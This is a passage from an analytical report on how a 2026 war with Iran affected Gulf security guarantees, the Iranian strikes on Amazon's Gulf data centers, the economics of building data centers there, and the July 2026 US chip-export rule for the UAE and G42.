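There are no known reports of Washington invoking the order, and the Congressional Research Service's June review of the war doesn't mention it. Officials may have relied on it in private. The order doesn't require formal invocation, since the duty to respond applies to any armed attack.

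There is little sign that the pledge got Qatar more help than neighbours without one. The emergency sales of March and May, worth more than $30 billion, also went to the UAE, Kuwait, Jordan and Israel. The UAE bought a long-range missile-defence radar, air-to-air missiles and bombs for its F-16s, while Qatar mostly restocked. Washington seems to have armed its partners according to what they needed and could pay for.

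### Did American protection work?

The case against American protection begins with the fact that Qatar, which the United States had promised to defend, had no say in the American decision that led to the attack on it. In January 2026 the Gulf governments reportedly advised Trump not to use force against Iran because they expected to be hit in return, and some refused to let their airspace be used for an attack. The United States attacked anyway, and by late March the GCC states had taken more than four times as many missiles and drones as Israel, which had started the war alongside the United States.

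In May Trump also threatened Oman, one of the states the United States was supposed to be protecting, saying it must keep the Strait of Hormuz open or "we'll have to blow them up". A month later Secretary of State Marco Rubio toured the region to reassure Gulf partners, promising that the United States would be "completely aligned" with them over Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *Rubio says U.S. won't do anything that would undermine Gulf security* (2026).

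Hosting Americans probably made a Gulf country a target, but wealth, distance and ties with Israel seem to have affected how often Iran fired at it. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still maintains that Iran aims at American bases and not at its neighbours, though he concedes that a rocket sometimes goes astray. But Iran also struck airports, refineries and gas plants, and some of its attacks hit American-run data centers. Reuters counted at least 135 strikes on 84 infrastructure sites in seven Gulf countries, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN STRIKE CAMPAIGN* (2026). Oman, which has few American troops, was hit far less than the others, but it also has the friendliest relations with Tehran. Among the five main hosts, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had the fewest American troops and took the most fire.

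Defenders of the American connection point to the interceptions. In June the head of the GCC said Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). That can't be true if Iran had fired only about 7,000, since many got through. Still, 135 strikes on infrastructure out of roughly 7,000 weapons is about 2 percent. Even if hits on bases and homes double or triple that figure, the defences stopped most of what they faced, and American systems such as Patriot and THAAD, which shoot down ballistic missiles, made many of the interceptions.

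A high interception rate matters less when a country's wealth is concentrated in a few places, as the single strike on Ras Laffan showed. Successful interceptions can also do damage. Falling debris twice hit the UAE's Habshan gas plant, which won't be fully working again until 2027. Air defences also did nothing to reopen the strait. About 93 percent of Qatar's gas exports passed through it before the war, and by late May those exports had practically stopped. The closure hurt Qatar's budget more than the missiles did, and the order made no specific promise about shipping.

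The remaining argument is that the Gulf states have no other country to turn to for defence. No other country has a comparable air-defence network in the region or stocks of interceptors on the scale these countries used. China buys much of the Gulf's oil and wanted the strait open, but by June it had announced no new initiative to help achieve that. The argument is weaker if the US cannot supply enough interceptors, and analysts worried early in the war that they were running short.

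These arguments are more compatible than they first appear. American weapons worked, and Gulf governments could not have replaced them in time. The executive order is harder to defend, because it neither deterred Iran nor got Qatar noticeably more help. It may have done more to deter Israel. CSIS expected the order to rule out another Israeli strike, and accounts of the war describe Iranian attacks on Qatar but no second Israeli strike.

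### What Gulf governments did next

Gulf governments bought more American weapons and looked for additional partners. In March the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each signed a defence agreement with Ukraine, which has years of experience against Iranian-designed drones. Turkey may also sell them air defences. The UAE reportedly let Israeli soldiers operate an Iron Dome battery on its territory for the first time.

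On 30 November Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed their own defence cooperation agreement. This is a considerable change, since Saudi Arabia led a blockade of Qatar from 2017 to 2021, but the announcement doesn't mention a duty to defend each other. None of these partners could replace the United States soon. They could fill some gaps, especially in cheap defence against drones, and would give the Gulf states other suppliers if an American delivery were late.

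The governments also kept talking to Tehran, some more willingly than others. Qatar hosted Iranian officials even after the strike on Ras Laffan. Pakistan publicly brokered the June deal, but sources cited in *Hit by Tehran during war, Qatar quietly aids US-Iran diplomacy* (Ghanem and Hendawi, 2026) said Qatar played an outsized role behind the scenes. Saudi Arabia called for de-escalation while reportedly carrying out its own strikes on Iran, and its fight with the Iran-backed Houthis in Yemen worsened later in the year.

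The UAE was the most hawkish Gulf government in the spring, but by 3 December its officials were at the White House with Qatari officials, trying to persuade Vice President JD Vance to revive the negotiations. This suggests that even the UAE wanted a settlement and thought that only Washington could deliver it.

The war also gave the Gulf hosts more to bargain with. Iran did considerable damage to the American bases. In the spring, the Pentagon's chief financial officer declined to estimate the cost of repairs, partly because nobody had decided what the American presence would look like or how much the hosts might pay. If Washington wants to rebuild the bases, it will need the hosts' permission and probably their money.

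### Can a guarantee influence AI choices?

Little evidence suggests that Washington has used its promise to Qatar as leverage over AI policy. The Congressional Research Service lists AI among the areas where the United States wants closer cooperation with the Gulf, but describes no case in which a government changed its AI policy in return for protection. Trump did tie Gulf security to a demand about Israel. In May he wrote that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and several other countries should have to join the Abraham Accords as part of a settlement with Iran.

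A guarantee is most useful for bargaining before the other side has it. Saudi Arabia had long wanted a defence treaty, and officials on both sides expected the crown prince to receive at least a promise like Qatar's when he visited Washington in November 2025. He left without one, and his reluctance to normalise relations with Israel was reportedly an obstacle. If so, Washington was willing to withhold a guarantee, but Riyadh would not normalise relations to get one. Qatar got its promise without that condition, and once Trump had signed it, Washington could use it as leverage only by threatening to withdraw it.

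The threat to revoke the order is weaker than it looks because Qatar would still have some American protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American help in a war is worth 100 units to Qatar, and that Qatar puts its chance of getting that help at 80 percent with the order and 70 percent without it, since the United States wants to keep its base there. Revoking the order would then reduce the expected value of American help from 80 units to 70. If Washington demanded that Qatar cancel a Chinese cloud contract, and Qatar saw a one-in-five chance that refusing would lead Washington to revoke the order, its expected loss from refusing would be only 2 units, so it would keep the contract if it was worth more than that.

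Washington could make a bigger threat, such as withdrawing its troops or delaying interceptors, and either would affect Qatar immediately. But the United States would lose its regional headquarters if it withdrew, and a shortage of interceptors would endanger the Americans at Al Udeid as well as nearby Qataris. A president would be unlikely to take that risk over a data center contract, and Qatar's leaders can see this too. A delayed chip licence is a much more believable threat, but it would affect Qatar less than the UAE or Saudi Arabia because Qatar has taken part in the AI boom mainly as an investor.

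US protection may still influence Gulf technology choices indirectly. American and Gulf air defences share data, which gives Washington a reason to object to Chinese equipment in those networks and gives the host countries a practical reason to agree. This concern applies to radar sites and military communications, and perhaps to nearby phone masts, but not to a ministry's or bank's choice of cloud provider. The clearest connection between the war and AI policy came in July, when BIS rewarded the UAE by loosening the chip rules for it, citing its wartime help.

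## Iranian attacks on American-run data centers

Some people expected AI to help the Gulf states secure American protection, although that protection has had little influence on their AI choices. They argued that Washington would have to defend Abu Dhabi or Riyadh if companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI had enough at stake there. This argument did badly in its first test, when Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers in the opening days of the war.

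### What Iran hit and what stopped working

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. On 1 March 2026, what Amazon at first called only "objects" struck a UAE data center and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026). Amazon soon confirmed that drones had hit two UAE sites directly and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

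A cloud company splits each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back each other up. A customer with copies in two zones can stay online if a fire shuts down one. Iran knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region at once, so the usual backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. More than 109 AWS services failed or slowed down. The disruption reached banks, payment systems, ride-sharing, food delivery and business software, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

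Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The military uses Amazon Web Services for several purposes, including running an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude. Nobody has shown that the military used the sites that were hit, and it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work.

Drone activity disrupted Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain again in late March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). On 1 April local media reported a missile strike on the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company that hosts Amazon equipment (Kanchwala, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*, 2026). By then Amazon listed its damaged sites as "hard down".

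The attacks resumed in July, after the ceasefire collapsed. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on a data center in Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another in Zallaq on 24 July, according to ICT Business. European satellite images show damage at both, but they neither confirm nor refute Iran's claim to have destroyed Amazon's facility. Customers noticed nothing because Amazon had moved them elsewhere months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026).

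On 15 September, Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. The table combines that notice, as reported in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, with the company's early March statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

| Amazon location | Early March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Running, with some knock-on faults | No permanent loss announced |
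| UAE, zone 2 | Badly impaired | Amazon can't restore data held only there |
| UAE, zone 3 | Badly impaired | Recovery work continues |
| Bahrain | One site damaged | Region offline, and Amazon can't restore data held only there |

Just Security overstates the outage in the UAE when it describes Amazon's servers in both countries as offline since early March. Amazon said most customers had rebuilt their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still access. It is replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no reopening date.

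### The threat to Stargate UAE

In an April video, the Revolutionary Guards threatened a much bigger target, Stargate UAE, with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian power plants (The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). The Straits Times reported that the video included a map of the site, whose location was not public at the time. The Guards had already named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

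The United States came close to meeting Iran's condition in July, when it bombed a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Iran cited that attack when it hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain, which were already out of service. There are no known reports of a strike on Stargate UAE. Iran may have doubted that its missiles would get through, or it may have wanted to preserve the threat, which gives Abu Dhabi a reason to press Washington for restraint as long as the campus stands.

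### Did American data centers protect their hosts?

Shortly before the war, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" for the Gulf states. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, which quotes Cook, described the idea as untested and noted that Qatar's guarantee and Saudi Arabia's defence agreement arguably came from ordinary diplomacy rather than investment pledges.

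The insurance could work by deterrence, if Iran expected an attack on American property in a country to bring American retaliation. But a threat of retaliation deters only if it adds to what the attacker already faces. The United States was bombing Iran before the first drone reached an Amazon data center, so damaging one can't have added much to the punishment. American property might deter better in peacetime, when an attack on it could start a war with the United States.

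Data centers that fail to prevent an attack could still draw an American response. The United States did help defend the Gulf, but there is no sign that it did more because Amazon had been hit. In July, US Central Command said some of its strikes were aimed at the forces that had attacked American troops in Jordan. No comparable statement about Amazon's losses is known.

Servers are also easier to replace than soldiers. Most of Amazon's customers moved to other regions, and the company planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so it could absorb the damage without asking for US military help. Cloud services are designed to run without any one site, which is good for customers but gives a president little reason to defend a particular data center in Bahrain.

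The loss of a finished Stargate UAE would be harder to accept, since a 1-gigawatt cluster could handle a noticeable share of OpenAI's work. That might give Washington a stronger reason to protect it, but would also make it a more attractive target for Iran.

American investments did not deter Washington from starting a war nearby in February, though Gulf governments might also have hoped they would. The United States attacked Iran even though Amazon's sites were within Iranian range. Just Security concludes that AI deals did not bind the United States to defend the Gulf, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh instead had to cope with the consequences of a war Washington chose to fight.

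### What war does to the economics

The Gulf's main attraction for data center companies was speed. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put an AI project first, while an American developer may wait years for a grid connection. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated the value of this speed by modelling a 100-megawatt data center full of Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries. They added up its costs and revenues over 12 years, plus its remaining value at the end, and discounted later income at about 6 percent a year, so a dollar earned sooner counts for more.

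An American site would be worth roughly $10 billion on this measure. A one-year delay would cost it about $540 million, more than the $441 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

Before the war, the model estimated that a project would take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Reaching the full 100 megawatts would take another year in either country. The UAE ranked first among the ten locations, mainly because of its speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then tried two war scenarios, and Just Security later summarised the milder one.

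| Scenario | Extra delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | War insurance, per year | Value of a UAE site compared with a US one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital spending | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 12 months | 20% | 1% of capital spending | 7.8% lower |

In the short war, the UAE loses 5.2 percentage points relative to the United States. Most of this probably comes from the delay. A six-month delay costs an American site $353 million, or about 3.5 percent of its value, and a similar loss in the UAE would erase the Emirati lead. Higher construction costs have a limited effect because they apply only to buildings, power and cooling. Chips and other computer equipment make up around 70 percent of the capital cost in the model and cost much the same everywhere.

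The insurance assumption looks optimistic. The study itself cites an estimate that the price of Gulf war cover rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to 5 percent of the insured value, which is ten times the rate in the short-war scenario. For a hypothetical $4 billion site, the owner would pay $20 million a year at the scenario's rate, but insuring the full amount at the quoted price would cost $200 million. Owners may insure only part of a site, and the price may have fallen since, but insurers were also limiting how much they would cover.

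The scenarios also leave out lost revenue. A 100-megawatt site of this type would earn nearly $200 million a month at first, so six months offline would cost almost $1.2 billion. Insurance on the building might not cover that loss or make up for customers who left.

However, six months may overstate the delay at Stargate UAE, the most important site. Its first 200 megawatts seem to have slipped by only a few months, though later phases could fall further behind.

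The pre-war figures are also uncertain. The 22-month figure is based largely on a projection for Stargate UAE. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* notes that nobody had yet built a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the country. It also found similar total costs in the UAE and the United States, without counting differences in connection time. If that is right, the Emirati advantage was small even before the war, and companies had other reasons for going there, such as subsidies, business tied to Gulf investment or a hedge against American delays.

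Some of those reasons still applied during the war. In the Carnegie model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5 percent. That is more than the 5.2 points the UAE loses relative to the United States in a short war, but less than the 11.3 points it loses in a prolonged one. A company with enough customers in the region could still do well there if the war were short. An American project that ran a year late would lose about 5.5 percent of its value and fall behind a UAE site in the short-war scenario. By December, however, the war had lasted nine months with no end in sight, and the prolonged scenario had become harder to dismiss.

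### Who kept building

Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon has told customers to leave the damaged regions. But Amazon says it remains committed to Bahrain and the UAE. It also continued to expand in the US, announcing a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September notice.

Work on the Abu Dhabi campus also continued. State-backed Emirati companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting and kept building, according to people cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in a Saudi business newspaper. Humain said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia was on schedule, and it was reportedly seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Companies that need investors have an incentive to report progress during a war, but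 Just Security also sees progress in satellite images of the Abu Dhabi campus, though it judges that the war has almost certainly slowed construction.

OpenAI reported "good progress" in September. Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco did not answer Reuters' questions about the campus. Continuing with a half-built site is also an easier decision than starting a new one, because much of the money has already been spent. The better test will be whether American companies commit to the later phases.

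Emirati officials are redesigning those phases to make them safer. They are considering underground buildings, and facilities inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The plans also include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling, The Straits Times reported. These changes will add costs and probably delays. They may also deepen Emirati dependence on the United States, which supplies many of the country's air defences, since hosting data centers would require the UAE to buy more protection rather than earn it.

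The attacks strengthened Washington's position in talks about new sites. If a data center in Texas earns as much as one in Abu Dhabi, American companies lose less when the government delays chip exports to the Gulf. They can also build in other countries. In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE drops to sixth of the ten countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to spread its foreign data centers among democratic allies to avoid relying heavily on the Gulf.

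Gulf governments also gained something from the attacks, though less. A chip delay hurts them less if they can't safely install the chips yet. They can also cite Iran's stated reason for attacking Amazon as an argument for hiring operators from other countries, since Iran would presumably hesitate to bomb a Chinese company. Emirati ownership doesn't offer that protection, because G42 was on Iran's list.

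Even so, the UAE needed American chips and partners at least as much as before, while American companies had more reason to build elsewhere. Washington could have used that advantage to ask the UAE for more. Instead, in July it made American chips much easier for the UAE to buy, days before Iran resumed its strikes on Bahrain's data centers.

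## The July 2026 rule for the UAE and G42's April 2027 deadline

On 10 July 2026 the UAE joined NATO countries and other US partners in Country Group A:5, the most favoured category in the US export rules. Most Emirati companies still can't buy American AI chips freely, although some news reports took the change to mean they could. BIS kept the licence requirement for chips going to the UAE and exempted a short list of recipients. The two Emirati companies on that list, G42 and its cloud unit Core42, will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts first.

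### What BIS changed and what it kept

BIS took the UAE out of the weapons-related groups D:3 and D:4, so exporters can now use several licence exceptions that those listings had blocked. For example, they can send a controlled drone to an Emirati arms fair for display without applying for a licence. Americans can also give more help to Emirati missile and drone programmes. Squire Patton Boggs points out that, although BIS did not advertise it, Emirati government bodies now appear eligible to receive cybersecurity items, including intrusion software and surveillance tools, under an exception that used to exclude them.

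Membership of A:5 normally gives a country access to an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military goods and many "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). For the UAE, BIS limited STA to recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

The same list governs AI chips. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would by itself have ended the chip licence requirement for the country, because BIS applies that requirement only to countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5. BIS therefore had to restore the requirement for the UAE. For the weaker ".b" tier, it did so by amending the regulation to name the country.

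For the strongest chips, BIS did not change the regulation and announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide licence requirement in the UAE. That requirement comes from the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule but had not formally repealed it by July. If BIS repeals the rule, it will probably have to name the UAE in the regulation for the strongest chips too, or the licence requirement there will end.

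As a result, an unlisted company in Abu Dhabi needs a licence for chips that a company in Brazil can normally buy without one, even though Brazil isn't in A:5.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other goods under STA? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
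| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | Not applicable |

Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Unlike the ordinary licence procedure, this one gives no formal role to the Pentagon, where some officials had distrusted G42.

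The CNBC story *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) noted that one sentence of the 17-page document covers MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI fund. That sentence is in BIS's introduction rather than the regulation, so each shipment to MGX still needs a licence, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). MGX may not need many licences, because the chip exemption depends on who receives and uses the goods, and the fund could apparently pay for chips that go to G42 or Microsoft.

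### Three shipments

Suppose a server maker wants to send racks of Nvidia GB300s to Microsoft's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi. Advanced computing items sent to the UAE need a licence unless the recipient is exempt. Microsoft is on the list of exempt companies, and its approval covers its subsidiaries. If Microsoft and its subsidiaries are the only end users, the server maker can ship any quantity without a licence, with no end date. Less than a year earlier, Microsoft needed licences for a fixed amount of computing power. Under the STA licence exception, Microsoft can also bring in thermal cameras to guard the site, provided the exporter keeps the required records.

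A place on the list doesn't override Part 744 of the export regulations, which controls exports according to their use and user. Covington explains that an exporter would still need a licence to supply a company that is headquartered in China or has its ultimate parent there. The exporter would also need one if it has reason to know that the chips will train a model for a Chinese organisation's military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction work.

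That is much less restrictive than Microsoft's 2024 licence, which banned training by anyone from an embargoed country. BIS closed part of the gap in November with a separate rule on data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies.

The exporter also needs no licence to send the same racks to G42 if it ships them by the deadline. The thermal cameras do need a licence, because G42 has no STA approval. The exporter should also check which G42 company will receive the racks. BIS extended the American companies' approvals to all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry covers only the holding company and G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has a separate entry. Khazna, the subsidiary that builds G42's data centers, isn't listed.

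The rule has no grace period for servers that G42 orders before the deadline but the exporter ships after it. It doesn't require G42 to return servers it already has, so G42 has a good reason to take deliveries early.

The last shipment is for a state-owned Emirati oil company that wants its own AI servers. The exemption for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, as the law firm Latham & Watkins warns exporters in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. So the supplier must apply for an ordinary licence, as it would have before July.

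The oil company can more easily rent computing power from Microsoft or Core42. US export rules define an end user as the person who receives and ultimately uses the goods. A customer that connects over the internet never receives a server, so it probably doesn't have to be on the list. The rule steers Emirati customers towards the listed providers, most of which are American.

### What happens on 6 April 2027

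BIS gives two descriptions of the deadline that don't match. According to the introduction to the Federal Register notice, if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. The regulation itself does not include that condition, and under it the approval will expire automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS".

The regulation's text is binding, and the introduction mainly helps people interpret it. On a strict reading of the text, G42 could become an American company and still lose its exemption if BIS issued no notice. BIS could also extend the exemption even if G42's ownership did not change.

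Law firms have tended to merge the two versions, and some got the date wrong. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April. Morgan Lewis adds 270 days to 6 April, although 6 April is already 270 days after the rule took effect.

If BIS does nothing, exporters will need licences for G42, as they did before July. G42 could apply to rejoin the list. The procedure allows 30 days for a decision and five more to notify the applicant, so G42 would have to apply by about 2 March to get an answer before the deadline, and earlier to leave time for BIS to amend the list.

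The automatic expiry is a fairly believable threat because officials only have to let G42's exemption lapse, whereas to revoke a licence they would have to act and then defend the decision to the companies that lose money. Letting the exemption lapse would also hurt American operators less than a general cutoff, since the eight American companies have no end date and could keep importing their own chips. The main losers on the American side would be the suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, and any company counting on chips that G42 was going to buy for Stargate UAE.

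But the threat is modest. G42 would lose its priority access to future chips and keep the ones it had already received. Washington could still license more at any time.

### Would G42 become American?

Within days of the rule, G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, it was in exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TNW. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42's executives had made no final decision, and the company declined to comment. No sale is known to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline.

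Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own part of G42, alongside the Emirati fund Mubadala. A minority American stake evidently wasn't enough for BIS, but it hasn't defined what would be. "U.S. company" could refer to where G42 is incorporated, where it is headquartered, or the nationality of its owners. Registering a holding company in Delaware would satisfy the first meaning but change very little. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly gone further, promising that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

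The vagueness gives Washington some room to bargain, since it can decide late what counts. It also lets a friendly administration accept a token change. And it makes G42 hard to sell, because a buyer would want to know that the company will keep its chip access before paying for a majority stake, while BIS has reason to wait for the sale before promising anything.

#### What American ownership would change in law

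G42's place of incorporation may matter more than the nationality of its shareholders. US export rules restrict what a "US person" may do anywhere in the world, including some support for Chinese military-related AI training. A company organised under American law is a US person under these rules, but an Abu Dhabi company doesn't become one just because Americans buy most of its shares. If G42 moved its data centers and contracts into an American company, the rules would apply directly to the business that runs them. If it instead added an American holding company on top and kept the rest in Emirati subsidiaries, the rules would apply mostly to the parent.

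In either case, American courts and regulators could demand records from the American company and punish it for violations. Just Security agrees that the change would give the US government greater oversight.

American ownership doesn't exempt anyone from the chip licence. TNW therefore goes too far when it argues that ownership is the only arrangement G42 wouldn't have to renew, because it "converts a licence into a property right". Microsoft needs to be on the list to receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, and an American company that isn't on it, such as Anthropic, would need BIS's permission. BIS can also remove a company from the list as quickly as it added it, and owning shares would not give anyone a legal right to future chips.

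#### What it might leave alone

Majority ownership doesn't always bring control. Founders can keep special voting shares, and a shareholder agreement can reserve some decisions for the minority. Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman. The American buyers might be investment funds that manage Gulf money, in which case some of the capital would still come from Abu Dhabi. BIS would have to look at voting rights, board seats and the source of the money to know who controlled the company.

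The data centers would stay within the Emirati authorities' reach no matter who owned G42, and its American owners would have the same reason as Microsoft to lobby against a cutoff.

### The dispute over what Washington got

Critics of the rule include former officials and researchers who work on chip controls. In the Just Security article, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the administration gave away control over computing power, potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and asked for very little in return. Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip exports under Biden, thinks the rule will worsen the chip shortage, create a competitor to American hyperscalers and open a back door for China, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt, citing the stake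 that entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

G42's history adds to the distrust. US intelligence assessed in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped China improve its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report cited by Il Foglio. G42 calls the allegation false and defamatory. In 2023, the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the company could be trusted. He ended up helping the UAE address Washington's concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by The Jerusalem Post.

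In support of the rule, the administration cites the UAE's help in the Iran war, its status as a Major Defense Partner and its promises to prevent diversion. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has disputed commentary on the rule that he considers inaccurate, and the company expects the rule to strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

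#### How far did Washington open the door?

Some of the press coverage misstated the law. Il Foglio's headline refers to lifting a "ban", but the UAE could already buy chips under licence, and G42 had done so. AFP's *US eases export controls on UAE* (2026) describes the change as "removing barriers" to sales of AI chips and military items, which is true only for the listed recipients. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) more accurately limited the change to the government and approved companies. Law firms spent much of July correcting the impression that the rule eased controls for the whole country.

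Their correction could make the rule seem less important than it is, though. The list is short, but it includes G42 and the American companies with the largest plans in the country, so the chips for most of the computing power planned for Abu Dhabi could arrive without a licence, at least until April 2027. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year and to save applicants a total of $950 in paperwork, but a single application can cover billions of dollars' worth of chips.

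The exemption has no quantity limit, but G42 can't use millions of chips in nine months. Even the UAE's ambitious target for the end of 2026 would take only about 250,000. Just Security describes the access as "near-unfettered" and says G42 can now buy millions of chips for data centers at home and abroad, but that claim depends on BIS renewing the exemption.

The reference to data centers abroad is also wrong, because the exemption applies only to chips going to or within the UAE. In most other countries, BIS wasn't enforcing a licence requirement against Emirati buyers, so G42 could already have equipped a site in France.

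The critics had a stronger case on Chinese access. The terms that kept Chinese users out had been attached to licences, and BIS attached no new terms to the exemption. Part 744 covers only some military and weapons uses. G42 has separately agreed to build a monitoring system, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes as a pilot that tracks every workload on G42's clusters and lets American partners check them in real time. If it works as described, it could catch activity that a licence condition would miss. But G42 had agreed to the system by February, and the July rule doesn't make the exemption depend on it.

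McGuire's point about the shortage is also consistent with the text of the rule. BIS promised that Emirati access would not compromise the building of American data centers, but it set no cap on exports and gave American buyers no priority. Chips that go to an American hyperscaler in Abu Dhabi may still serve American customers, so the United States may lose the use of fewer chips than are shipped. The concern is harder to dismiss for chips that G42 buys for itself.

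#### What did the UAE give in return?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites little that was new. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), says the UAE "reaffirmed" its May 2025 promise to match its own AI build-out with investment in American data centers. The Federal Register notice values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, a figure that probably includes shares and bonds, or money the UAE has only pledged. BIS lists no new commitment about China.

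The UAE did help the United States during the war. It took more Iranian fire than any other Gulf state, and BIS credits it with a "key role" in the American campaign. It gave that help before the rule was issued, so the rule looks more like a reward than a trade. A reward can still make sense if it encourages other governments to help in future.

The rule may also have been a reward that the UAE was in a good position to ask for. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to TNW, that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. Semafor notes that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years. The rule took effect two days after Trump declared the ceasefire with Iran over, when Washington had strong reasons to maintain good relations with its Gulf partners. This does not prove that the UAE threatened to withhold anything. But the UAE got what it had long wanted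 when the United States needed it unusually badly, whereas the UAE's need for chips normally gives the United States the leverage.

In part of the rule, Washington made a concession to American companies by giving up a means of pressure that had been hurting them. The eight companies on the list can now plan their Emirati sites without risking the kind of delay Microsoft faced in 2025, and they got better terms than G42 did.

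Supporters of looser chip exports also argue that strict controls helped China. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, says broad controls ceded influence over AI in the Middle East to Beijing. That is plausible for cloud services but less so for chips, because Huawei had so few to export.

The rule also benefits some Emirati investment in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks, and some deals involving sensitive technology require a filing. Investors that qualify for STA can avoid some of those filings. Egan and colleagues suggest that every company on the new list will benefit, but Morgan Lewis reads the rule more narrowly, and the text supports that reading. G42 and Core42 have no STA approval, so among Emirati investors only the government itself seems to benefit. MGX does not,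 because it is a state-backed company and not a government agency.

The critics are therefore right that Washington obtained few new promises, but "gave away control" is too strong. BIS can rewrite the list at any time, and it kept a deadline for the company it trusted least. G42 has not yet become American, which is the largest concession on offer. If BIS extends the exemption in April 2027 without that change, the critics' description will be much more accurate.

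### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel

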